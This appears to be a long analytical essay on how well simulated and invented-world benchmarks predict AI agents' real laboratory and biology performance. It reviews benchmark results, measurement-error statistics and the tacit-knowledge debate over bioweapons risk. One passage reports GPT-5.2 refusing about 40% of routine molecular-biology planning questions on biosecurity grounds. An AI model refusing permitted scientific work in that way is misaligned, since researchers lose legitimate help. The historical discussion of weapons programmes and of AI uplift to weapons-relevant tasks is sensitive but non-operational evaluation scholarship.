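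(10/1² + 16/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 11.2.

But the two results differ by 6, which is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference (√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2). The two laboratories probably didn't measure the same thing, and 11.2 may be wrong for both. A biochemist would look for a difference in temperature, enzyme source or how each group defined a unit, and would need to know which of these tends to matter. An agent in an invented world would just measure the enzyme again.

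Two recent tests are meant to measure parts of this work. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 biology research tasks, many of which require the model to find a particular paper, patent, clinical trial or database entry. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on comparable tasks in the team's earlier test, which used multiple-choice questions and often supplied the relevant material. These scores are the best on the leaderboard kept by Edison Scientific, the company behind the test.

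| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in a patent | 90.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Find a fact in the text of a research paper | 85.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Read a figure supplied as an image | 66.3% | GPT-5.2 |
| Find and read a figure in a supplied paper | 64.4% | GPT-5.2 |
| Find the right paper, then read the figure | 42.6% | GPT-5.2 |
| Find a record in a scientific database | 45.3% | Gemini 3 Pro |

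GPT-5.2 loses only about two points when it has to locate a figure within a paper, but it loses another 22 when it also has to find the paper. The models are older than GPT-6, and newer ones would probably do better. But the table shows that using the literature takes several different skills. Models were already good at finding facts in running text while they still struggled with figures and databases, which hold much of the detail in biology.

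An invented world removes what a model could look up as well as what it remembers, and search tools matter at least as much as memory. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an earlier set of literature questions on which models did much better once they could search a collection of the relevant papers.

The second test, *LifeSciBench* by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is broader. For it, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks based on their own kinds of work, such as comparing evidence, planning experiments and judging whether a treatment is ready for trials. Each task has its own marking scheme, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes by earning at least 70% of the points. OpenAI developed the test, and its specialized model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%.

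GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. Its answers were often partly right. On 109 tasks it usually failed but still earned at least half of the points, for instance when it identified the relevant evidence but overlooked a constraint. Models had only one chance to answer and could not ask questions, so a scientist working with GPT-Rosalind might get better results than these.

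Neither test contains much real disagreement. Laurent and colleagues told most of their question writers to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. Liu, Ho and colleagues required either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of experts. These rules make fair marking possible, but they exclude the questions on which the literature is hardest to use. The closest exceptions are 150 questions in *LABBench2* in which the model has to say why a panel of experts judged a named study unsuitable for answering a particular medical question. But the model assesses only one study at a time and is told that the experts rejected it.

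Tests on real biology also trigger refusals, which invented worlds avoid. In a separate run of *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of 14 questions on planning molecular biology experiments, citing biosecurity, and these refusals lowered its score.

### Which way the error runs

A recall-free score doesn't measure how much prior knowledge helps an agent, or how well the agent finds and judges that knowledge. The first omission can make the score underestimate success on real problems, and the second can make it overestimate success. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the problems in an invented world. On real problems, its background knowledge lets it solve half of those it would otherwise fail, so its success rate rises to 70%. But every real problem also depends on one published result, which the agent finds with probability a. Its real success rate is then 0.7a.

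The score of 40% understates the agent's ability if the agent finds the result it needs more than 57% of the time, and overstates it if the agent finds the result less often. If the result is in the text of a paper and the agent finds it 85% of the time, as the best model did in *LABBench2*, the agent solves about 60% of the real problems. If the result is in a figure and the agent finds it 43% of the time, it solves about 30%.

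Recall-free scores are therefore most likely to understate ability in well-documented fields, where the important facts are written down plainly and established theory is reliable. Much of the documented work that worries safety evaluators is like this, at least the part that involves finding and understanding instructions. The understatement should be greater when the test uses altered laws, because expectations that are sound in the real world then mislead the agent, and greater still when only the exact formula counts as success.

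Invented-world tasks are more likely to overstate real ability where the literature is thin or contradictory, or where the crucial details are in figures, databases and supplementary files, as is often the case in new research. An agent that does well when it can easily repeat any measurement may do badly when it has to choose between two papers and lacks the resources to check either. Theory can also be wrong at the edge of a field, so the willingness to abandon a familiar law becomes valuable again there, and altered worlds do test this.

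Designers could measure part of this error directly with Oblinger's alien biology, whose background descriptions can change while the world stays the same. They could run an agent with accurate descriptions, with misleading ones and with none to see how much it gains from good information and how well it copes with bad information. Two models with the same recall-free score might differ a great deal on both.

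## How does real laboratory evidence differ from simulated evidence?

An agent that has found the right papers must still decide whether to trust its own measurements. In most simulators this is easy, because every reading is the true value plus, at most, some random error. Real readings can also be wrong for reasons other than chance, such as two swapped tubes or a machine that needed cleaning.

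### What simulators mean by noise

Some simulators add no noise. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes SciGym, a simulated laboratory built from 350 published models of biological processes. Each model is a set of equations for how the amounts of different molecules change over time. The researchers deleted the reactions and replaced the molecules' names with random codes to stop agents from recalling the answer. An agent has up to 20 rounds to set starting amounts, see exactly how every molecule responds, and propose the missing reactions.

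The agents did badly even with perfect data. Duan and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the 137 smallest systems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 38% of the reactions it proposed on average, and it found about 32% of the true ones. When a correct answer also had to name the molecules that change a reaction's speed without being used up, these figures fell to 21% and 17%. As systems grew from two reactions to ten, the relative error in the curves predicted by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 rose from about 0.1 to 0.55.

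SciGym includes a noise experiment, but the agents never saw noisy data. After they had submitted their models, the researchers randomly shifted the starting amounts and compared each submitted model with the true one. Larger shifts produced larger differences between the two. This means that the agents had fitted the conditions they happened to try, not that noisy data confused them. Duan and colleagues list the lack of realistic noise as a limitation.

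Most invented worlds add random error of a known form, as Ji and colleagues do in *Unsatz*. In SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues also base the size of the error on real data. A simulator can also replay real measurements. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes virtual instruments that an agent operates through the same software as real ones. If the agent chooses a setting between two recorded ones, the instrument estimates the value from neighbouring measurements. The agent therefore encounters any oddities the original equipment left in the record. But it can't do much to investigate them, because repeating a reading only draws on the same record.

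Random error is the easiest kind to deal with, since an agent can average it away. Errors that many readings share are much harder. Suppose that single readings scatter with a standard deviation of s, and that everything measured in one batch also shifts together by an amount that varies between batches with a standard deviation of b. If an agent takes n readings in each of k batches, the typical error of its average is

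√(b²/k + s²/(kn)).

If random errors in single readings have a standard deviation of s = 10, and errors shared by a whole batch have a standard deviation of b = 8, a hundred readings in one batch leave an error of about 8.1, while sixteen readings spread over four batches leave 4.7. In a simulator with purely random noise, b is zero and the hundred readings are more accurate, with an error of 1 against 2.5. An agent could learn from such a simulator to repeat the same measurement many times, which in a laboratory can produce a very precise but wrong answer.

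### What real records contain

Shared errors are only one of the problems in ordinary laboratory records.

| Problem | Example | How a scientist might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed control | A sample that should read zero reads high | Compare each control with its expected value |
| Contaminated sample | A trace of one sample gets into another | Repeat the test from fresh stock |
| Batch effect | Everything measured on Tuesday reads high | Spread each group over several days |
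| Mislabelled tube | Two patients' samples change places | Compare the data with a known trait, such as blood type |
| Ambiguous image | Two touching colonies look like one | Ask a second person to count |
| Missing entry | Nobody wrote down the temperature | Ask whoever did the work |

*LabVLA* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, adds drifting hardware, varying reagents and unexpected failures, and concludes that no cleaned-up test captures them. Researchers often discover such problems in the middle of an analysis, when they have already formed a view. *GeneBench-Pro*, an OpenAI test of long biological analyses, requires the agent to watch for outliers, batch effects and data-entry errors. Models often continued with an analysis that had looked plausible at first but was wrong.

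An agent can also add its own errors. The marking scheme for *BixBench3* (2026), a test of large computational biology analyses, has categories for agents that mix up sample identities, leave out samples, or fill a results file with placeholder values. The placeholders are probably the most harmful because they hide gaps that a reader would otherwise notice.

*DISCERN* (2026) tests whether agents notice bad data by planting defects in real public data sets and pairing them with clean versions. Its 203 tasks run from preparing data to forming hypotheses, so a marker can see whether an agent that spotted a contaminated signal still treated it as a real biological signal later on. Without the clean versions, an agent that called every data set faulty would get full marks.

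### When the right answer is that the experiment failed

Suppose a baker wants to know whether two bags of oat flour contain traces of wheat. A laboratory uses a test that changes colour when wheat is present, and includes wheat flour and a blank with no flour as controls.

| Sample | Expected reading | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | About 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Blank | About 0.05 | 0.81 |
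| Oat flour A | Unknown | 0.84 |
| Oat flour B | Unknown | 0.79 |

The blank contains no flour, so something else must have changed its colour. Perhaps wheat dust got into the liquid that all four samples share, or somebody skipped a rinse. Both bags of oats look contaminated, but this test can't show whether they are, so the laboratory should find the fault and start again.

Bayes' rule shows how much the blank matters:

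new odds = old odds × (chance of a high reading with wheat / chance of a high reading without it)

Suppose the baker initially thought there was a 20% chance of wheat in bag A, which is odds of 0.25. If a working test reads high for 95% of flours with wheat and 5% of those without, a high reading multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability to 83%. But when the blank also reads high, a sample without wheat is about as likely to read high as a sample with it, so a high reading multiplies the odds by about 1 and the probability stays at about 20%.

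An agent used to random noise might instead subtract the blank's reading from bag A's, get 0.03, and report a small trace of wheat. Or it might never have asked for a blank, because in a simulator where tests can't fail, a blank always gives the expected reading and running one wastes part of the budget.

### The same kind of task in a simulator and a laboratory

AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE, lets models choose experiments both in simulation and on real equipment. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. In the main task, a model must find a mixture of four to eight ingredients that produces a target colour, usually in no more than 12 trials.

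GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for this kind of search in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratories, and the other models generally did better in simulation too. The models met the strict target in three of 54 four-ingredient runs in Sydney and in none of 54 eight-ingredient runs. Possible causes of the drop include imperfect simulators, measurement noise and equipment that doesn't deliver exactly what the model specified. Delivery errors depend on the material. In a separate task with resins, the share of transfers that met the target fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker, so a simulator with one fixed error rate would be wrong for most of the resins.

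In some runs, the researchers made the equipment start delivering the wrong volumes without telling the model. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs. Gemini, which had the best search score in the laboratories, failed in all three of its runs. Kimi noticed that its new results didn't match its old ones but attributed the difference to noise. Claude retested an old mixture and correctly concluded that something had changed, but kept combining results from before and after the change until the last round. If six of eight readings come from before a shift of 4 units, the average of all eight is still 3 units away from the new value.

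AISLE, which a start-up founder initiated and four universities led jointly, covers a narrow and fairly forgiving kind of chemistry. Its designers chose it because the experiments are cheap, quick and easy to repeat. AISLE also allows only 12 trials, so every bad reading is a significant loss. DeepTech深科技 describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 had far more room for error. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, GPT-5 cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%.

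### Reading everyday results

Invented-world tasks give measurements as numbers, but in a laboratory somebody often has to extract those numbers from a photograph first. In November 2026, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks drawn from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. Agents receive photographs of plates and gels, microscope images and instrument readings, then have to interpret them, find mistakes and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, the test is needed because everyday work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations, while older tests rely on images that researchers had picked for publication.

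With the reasoning effort set very high, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. That is a large gain from one OpenAI model to a later one, so the remaining weaknesses may not last long. But OpenAI warns that a higher score doesn't make a model's laboratory judgment reliable, and says models still need to improve at reading images, checking controls and using the context of an experiment.

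In one task, for example, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two band patterns in a gel but matched them to the wrong identities, so it chose the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. That figure understates its errors because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. On a plate of 100 colonies, for instance, missing 10 and counting 22 empty spots would give a total of 112.

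OpenAI sells the models it tested, and the comparison shows its newest model well ahead of its predecessor. But the company has also published clear examples of that model failing, which makes the results easier to trust.

### Choosing the next experiment

Reading a result correctly is useful only if the agent then acts on it sensibly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. It comes from the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to *LABBench2*. Each task gives the agent what a laboratory knew at a certain moment. The agent has to interpret the records and commit to a next step, and a marker checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

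GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18.4% and 29.6%. Agents met 47% of the criteria for saying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The agents often had the right idea but gave it too little priority. In one task, a compound that kills cells also very strongly activates a particular signal, and the records don't show whether the signal causes the deaths or merely accompanies them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second.

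Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence for each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. For the cell-death task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With these additions, GPT-6 Astra got all five right.

| Decision | Score before the hint | Score after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Which two experiments to do next | 20% | 75% |
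| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Selecting candidate genetic transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence across data sets | 35% | 60% |
| How to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

The company concludes that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. That seems partly right, since the hints contain no biological facts. But the hints identify which principle applies, and knowing that is a large part of what an experienced scientist contributes. The people who wrote the hints also knew the answers, whereas a scientist in the middle of a project might not know which hint to give, and a novice almost certainly wouldn't. With one model and one hinted run per task, the experiment can show that the model sometimes has knowledge it failed to use, but not how often.

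The scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of laboratory decisions, because Gamow Labs reworked any task that a trial agent passed too easily and looked for decisions with a recorded reason behind them. Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it offers to produce more tasks of this kind for partners, and that offer is most attractive if current models do poorly but look easy to improve.

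### Predicting whether a reaction will work

In chemistry, the gap between knowledge and laboratory judgment looks even wider. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models 800 basic questions about the structure and properties of molecules, such as how many rings a molecule contains. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9%, and most other leading models scored nearly as high.

The researchers then tested the models on unpublished results from their own laboratory. They picked 640 ordinary reactions, half of which had worked, gave each model the ingredients and conditions, and asked whether the reaction succeeded. Guessing would be right half the time, and even the strongest models did only modestly better. Most models were too optimistic, though the Claude models were not. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help much and sometimes made its predictions worse, which suggests that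 the models lacked knowledge that reasoning couldn't supply.

A simple statistical model did better than every language model on seven of the eight types of reaction. But the company had trained the statistical model on its own results, so that model could learn what tends to work on the company's equipment, while the language models had to answer from general chemistry. The comparison therefore reflects the value of local experience as much as the language models' ability in chemistry.

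In a final task, the models saw 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in their catalyst, the substance that speeds a reaction up, and had to say which one had worked. None did significantly better than chance. The test is too small to rule out a little skill, however. The 95% margin of error for 95 yes-or-no answers is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 95) = 0.10,

so a model that was really right 55% of the time would usually be indistinguishable from one that was guessing.

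Wang and colleagues work for onepot AI, a company that automates small-molecule synthesis. They call for closer links between language models and private laboratory data, which their company has. The tested models could not try a reaction and learn from it, and GPT-6 was not among them, so the results describe unaided prediction by slightly older models.

### How strongly to believe a result

Even clean data require a decision about how much they prove. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 hypotheses from published biology, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its score for each answer is the Brier score,

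(p − θ)²,

where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if a direct experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, so someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than that. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they assigned the higher probability to the true one about three times out of four, but their probabilities were generally too low. They also tended to adjust their probabilities after a single result by more than the evidence justified. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the task scored 0.177.

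Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It still gave probabilities of about the right size, but it had lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were likely. An agent may therefore be able to learn a general sense of how confident to be from an invented world, and an evaluator may be able to test for it there. But knowing which evidence matters in a particular field seems to require experience of that field.

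This test is easier than real laboratory work would be, because the researchers first removed hypotheses whose results came mainly from technical faults. Most of the researchers work for Edison Scientific, which develops AI for research, and the best results in the study come from the company's own model.

### Conventions that nobody writes down

Laboratories also differ in what they count as a good result, and an outsider may not find the rules written down. Some conventions are shared across a whole field and appear in textbooks. One that a language model has almost certainly read about is the p-value limit in studies that search the human genome for links with a trait. Researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in these studies, while 0.05 is enough in many other experiments. The limit is strict because a genome search involves roughly a million separate tests, and a limit of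 0.05 would let through about 50,000 false alarms.

Local conventions are more of a problem. Wang and colleagues called a reaction successful if enough of the desired molecule was present, but how much is enough depends on what the laboratory needs it for. A yield that is sufficient for a small test may be too low for a factory. A language model could predict the chemistry correctly and still be marked wrong because it applied a different threshold. The company's statistical model could learn the threshold from examples without anyone stating it.

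The same is true of quality. In the DNA preparation task in LabBench, the five agents compared charts of the fragment sizes that each method produced. All five chose the chart with the higher peak size and ignored a broad shoulder of large, uncut pieces beside it. The laboratory had chosen the cleaner chart. A hint to judge each chart by its whole shape changed GPT-6 Astra's answer. A new colleague might get that kind of advice in the first week and never see it in a published method.

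The choice of controls and next steps also depends on local knowledge. The wheat test needs a blank in every run if the laboratory also handles bread flour, and perhaps less often if it doesn't. The decision to repeat a strange result or move on may depend on how long the cells take to grow, who has booked the machine, and whether recent strange results turned out to be real. People who work together learn these things without discussing them.

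An invented world can contain hidden conventions, but its author has to make them up, along with its papers and colleagues. An agent that learned these conventions would show only that it can adapt to local rules. Evaluating AI on hazardous work is also difficult because nobody can publish a test built from that work's records.

### Judgment or conformity

A test that marks agents against one laboratory's decision assumes that the decision was right. Sometimes it was only one of several reasonable choices. Suppose that, faced with the same records, 50% of experts would do experiment A next, 30% would do B and 20% would do C. The chance that two randomly chosen experts agree is

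0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

A competent expert would then match the laboratory's choice 38% of the time, and an agent that always picked the most popular option would match it 50% of the time. GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the LabBench criteria on core decisions. That score would be about as good as anyone could do if experts really were this divided, but poor if nearly all of them agreed.

Biologists reviewed every LabBench task, which should have removed unreasonable criteria, but a reviewer can approve the laboratory's choice without ruling out the alternatives. The hints are better evidence that the choices weren't arbitrary, because in all five cases a general scientific principle was enough to lead GPT-6 Astra to the laboratory's answer. Of the 406 criteria, however, 182 were met by no agent, and the five cases leave most of those unexplained. Some of these failures probably reflect a weakness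 that all the models share, and others may reflect one laboratory's habits, which no outsider could have guessed.

To separate the two, several scientists from other laboratories could make the same decisions without seeing the answer. Criteria on which they agree measure judgment, and the rest could count for less or accept more than one answer. The agent could also be marked against what later turned out to be true. Wan and Zhu's *TwinLab-Bench* does something close to this by giving the marker the laboratory's records from after the point where the agent takes over. In some of its tests, the laboratory had run into a problem and eventually solved it, so an agent can get credit for finding the real cause even if the laboratory's first guess was wrong. This works for diagnosing faults but less well for choosing between projects, because the records seldom show what would have happened if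 the laboratory had done a different experiment.

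## How far is hands-on skill a barrier that written tasks cannot measure?

Laboratory records leave out whatever the staff did not think to write down or could not put into words. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and remarked that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014, *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*). Some biosecurity researchers believe that a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making biological weapons. If they are right, an AI system could do very well in invented worlds and written exams without making anyone much more dangerous.

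### A measurement that only Moscow could make

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a harmless example from physics. Several groups wanted to know how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after something sets it ringing, because sapphire looked promising for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. They express this as a quality factor, Q. The vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in a time

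τ = Q / (πf),

where f is the number of vibrations per second. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of Q as high as 4 × 10⁸. At 40,000 vibrations per second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, that gives a ringing time of 53 minutes. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, which gives less than seven minutes.

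The measurement is difficult because the crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and the thread, its clamp and the remaining air all drain energy. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(support)

If the crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ but the support limits it to 5 × 10⁷, the measured Q is about 4.4 × 10⁷, so a poor support makes an excellent crystal look ordinary.

The Moscow group had published a book that mentioned the need for a film of fat between thread and crystal and included a drawing of a very short thread, but physicists in Glasgow still could not match the group's results. In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Moscow physicist returned the next year, and after another week of work, in June 1999, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. By September,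 a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the result at Stanford with nobody from Moscow present.

When repeated runs gave the same value, the Glasgow group tended to accept it after a morning, while the visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days. He pumped out less air for trial runs, which halved the waiting time. He used much shorter threads, with fine silk in place of the group's steel piano wire, and sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found that only some people's skin worked, and began recording whose grease was on which thread.

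Little of this was hands-on skill. The Moscow group could have written down the thread length, the air pressure and the number of days to keep trying, but they did not realise that outsiders needed to know these things, and the outsiders did not know what to ask. The right amount of grease was harder to convey. One physicist could judge it from the band it left on the crystal but could not state it.

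An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Moscow results independently, so personal contact was not strictly necessary. But the visits also convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Moscow results were real, which kept them going through months of failure. An agent in an invented world usually starts with that confidence, because the author guarantees an answer.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

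Collins's later *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. The biosecurity researchers Revill and Jefferson adapted this scheme, calling the kinds weak, somatic and communal. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't, perhaps because it is secret or because nobody thought to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group with different expertise, none of whom has all of it.

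| Kind | Could an invented world detect it? | Could a text test detect it? | Could bench work detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No, but it could test whether an agent can discover an unstated condition | Yes, if an expert first puts it into words | Yes |
| Somatic | No | No, only whether someone can describe the skill | Yes |
| Communal | No, but it could test how well agents share what they know | Only the parts that individuals can state | Yes, if a whole team works together for long enough |

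A text test of weak tacit knowledge also has to stay private, because publishing the answers makes that knowledge explicit.

A language model can pick up knowledge that nobody has put into words, if that knowledge leaves enough traces in text. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* gives the rules of language as an example of collective knowledge, the third kind in Collins's original scheme, which belongs to a whole society. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the other two kinds, but sees no way to do so for this one. Yet language models have become fluent without anyone giving them a complete set of rules, because billions of sentences show the rules in use. A model has much less to learn from when the knowledge is how a correctly greased crystal looks, because that leaves very few traces in text.

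### The case that skill limits weapons work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest historical argument. *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) argues that intangible factors hold back small programmes as well as large ones, and covert programmes most of all, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. Her 2014 book with the same main title compares the past programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and a Japanese cult, and concludes that obtaining materials and equipment was much easier than learning to use them.

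*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet institute that designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a production site, where the staff could not make it. They took five years to achieve production. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when some of the designers came to work beside them, and they also had to adapt the method to local equipment and conditions. These were trained people with state support, so it seems reasonable to expect an untrained person with a set of instructions to do worse.

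Organisation matters in this account because knowledge that a team holds collectively is lost when the team breaks up. Secret programmes also tend to keep their teams apart. Reviewers of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) add that such programmes often chose staff for loyalty over expertise, and that some Soviet staff falsified results.

The historical evidence depends on what counts as success, though. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that the book never clearly defines it. An army wants weapons that are precise and predictable, so a programme can fall short of the army's requirements and still be able to kill many people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a working weapon is one that can cause mass casualties. By that standard, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. The definition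 leaves out cruder attacks with local effects, so the argument does not show that those are difficult.

Three failures are also weak statistical evidence. If each of the smaller programmes had a 50% chance of success, there was still a one-in-eight chance that all three would fail. They suffered from bad management, political interference or corruption as well as missing skills, and it is hard to say how much each problem contributed. All three ended before language models were available to help.

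Jefferson and colleagues draw on more ordinary evidence, from students and amateurs doing harmless biology. In iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, teams usually get a lot of guidance from senior scientists, and students trained in biology do most of the laboratory work. One student who had planned to do both modelling and laboratory work gave up the latter after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. In an amateur group in Manchester, members found that the hardest part of one project was using a pipette, the hand-held tool for moving small volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said the proper technique had taken them weeks to learn.

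Jefferson and colleagues do not argue that there is no threat. They point out a tension in the claims made for synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer. If the field succeeds, outsiders will need less skill and the barrier will weaken. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, quote two policy analysts who expected this and described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Few others in policy circles discussed tacit knowledge at the time. Marris and colleagues list six influential reports on biotechnology and security, none of which contains the term.

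### SecureBio's reply

By 2026 the term "tacit knowledge" was common enough for scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to argue that people rely on it too much. In October, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues objected in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn, and proposed a spectrum instead.

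| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

These estimates come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not from a controlled study. But they fit the Manchester amateurs' experience, and the Soviet site's problems belong mainly in the bottom two rows. Although both sides use the word "myth" in their titles, they agree more than this suggests. SecureBio accepts that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, and most of Jefferson and colleagues' examples of difficult handwork involve people who had been learning for weeks.

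Jia and colleagues also argue that basic skills are widely held. American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students take part in iGEM each year. The iGEM figure is weak evidence about someone working alone, because the teams have supervisors. The number of degrees doesn't measure how quickly a novice could learn, but at that rate the United States would produce more than a million graduates in eight years. Many of them will have some laboratory training, so a barrier made only of basic technique would not stop them.

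The main disagreement is about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. SecureBio's scientists argue that the simplest route requires only foundational skills, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers every stage from research to a working weapon, each of which requires different expertise. Nobody can settle this with an open experiment, and much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different outcomes in mind.

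Whether a skill is in the hands also says less about its difficulty than how soon a learner finds out about a mistake. In an essay defending the barrier, Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, writes that students sometimes try pipetting more than 50 times before it works. Roughly,

time to learn = number of attempts × time until each result is known.

Fifty attempts take about four hours at five minutes each, but nearly a year if a mistake shows up only after a week and the learner has to wait for each result before trying again. Even then, the learner may see only that something failed, without knowing which step caused it. A reader who had handled DNA replied to Olvera that basic coordination is enough for most of this work, and that introductory chemistry courses teach students to spot common measurement errors. That is probably true of skills with quick feedback, but much less so of skills with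 slow feedback.

### Whose skills run short

The same gain in reasoning can matter very differently to two people. Suppose that a harmless but difficult project succeeds only if someone can carry out the steps by hand and can also work out what went wrong when they fail. If the two abilities are independent, the chance of success is

P = h × j,

where h is the chance that the person's handwork is good enough and j is the chance that their judgment is. In this invented example, an AI system raises j from 20% to 80% and leaves h unchanged.

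| Person | Handwork (h) | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Recent graduate | 80% | 16% | 64% |

AI help makes both people four times as likely to succeed, but the novice still fails 24 times out of 25, while the graduate goes from probably failing to probably succeeding. The need for hands-on skill can therefore be a strong barrier for novices and still give little reassurance about AI, because the largest absolute gains go to people who already have that skill. A team of experienced specialists would gain less than the graduate because its judgment is already good.

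Some evidence suggests that trained people do gain from AI help. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing a January 2026 interview with biosecurity policy specialist Richard Moulange, says Anthropic's research found that biologists with doctorate-level training did better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and that the effect grew with each generation of models. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, and doing better on selected tasks does not necessarily mean succeeding in a whole project.

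### What reasoning can replace

Diagnosing a new failure is the laboratory skill most like an invented-world task. Suppose an experiment has failed and there are 20 equally likely causes. Someone who checks them one at a time will need about ten tests on average. Someone who designs each test to rule out half of the remaining causes will need four or five. An expert who knows from experience that only three of the causes are plausible will need one or two, even when checking them one at a time. Good reasoning can therefore make up for much of the missing experience, and an invented-world score may partly measure that reasoning.

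But this works only if the true cause is on the list. Clever test design would not have helped the Glasgow physicists if they had never thought of comparing one person's skin with another's. A model that has read widely may suggest more causes than a novice would think of, but invented-world tasks are designed to make that knowledge useless. Reasoning also helps less when each test takes weeks or poor handwork spoils the tests.

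Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already put into words much of what a technical project needs, and that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their evidence comes from conversations with three models from 2024, so it concerns the quality of the advice, not what a person could do with it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to arguments of this kind that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not confer skill. The first objection is strongest where feedback is slow, since a learner can discover bad pipetting advice the same afternoon but would lose a month by following bad advice about a month-long procedure.

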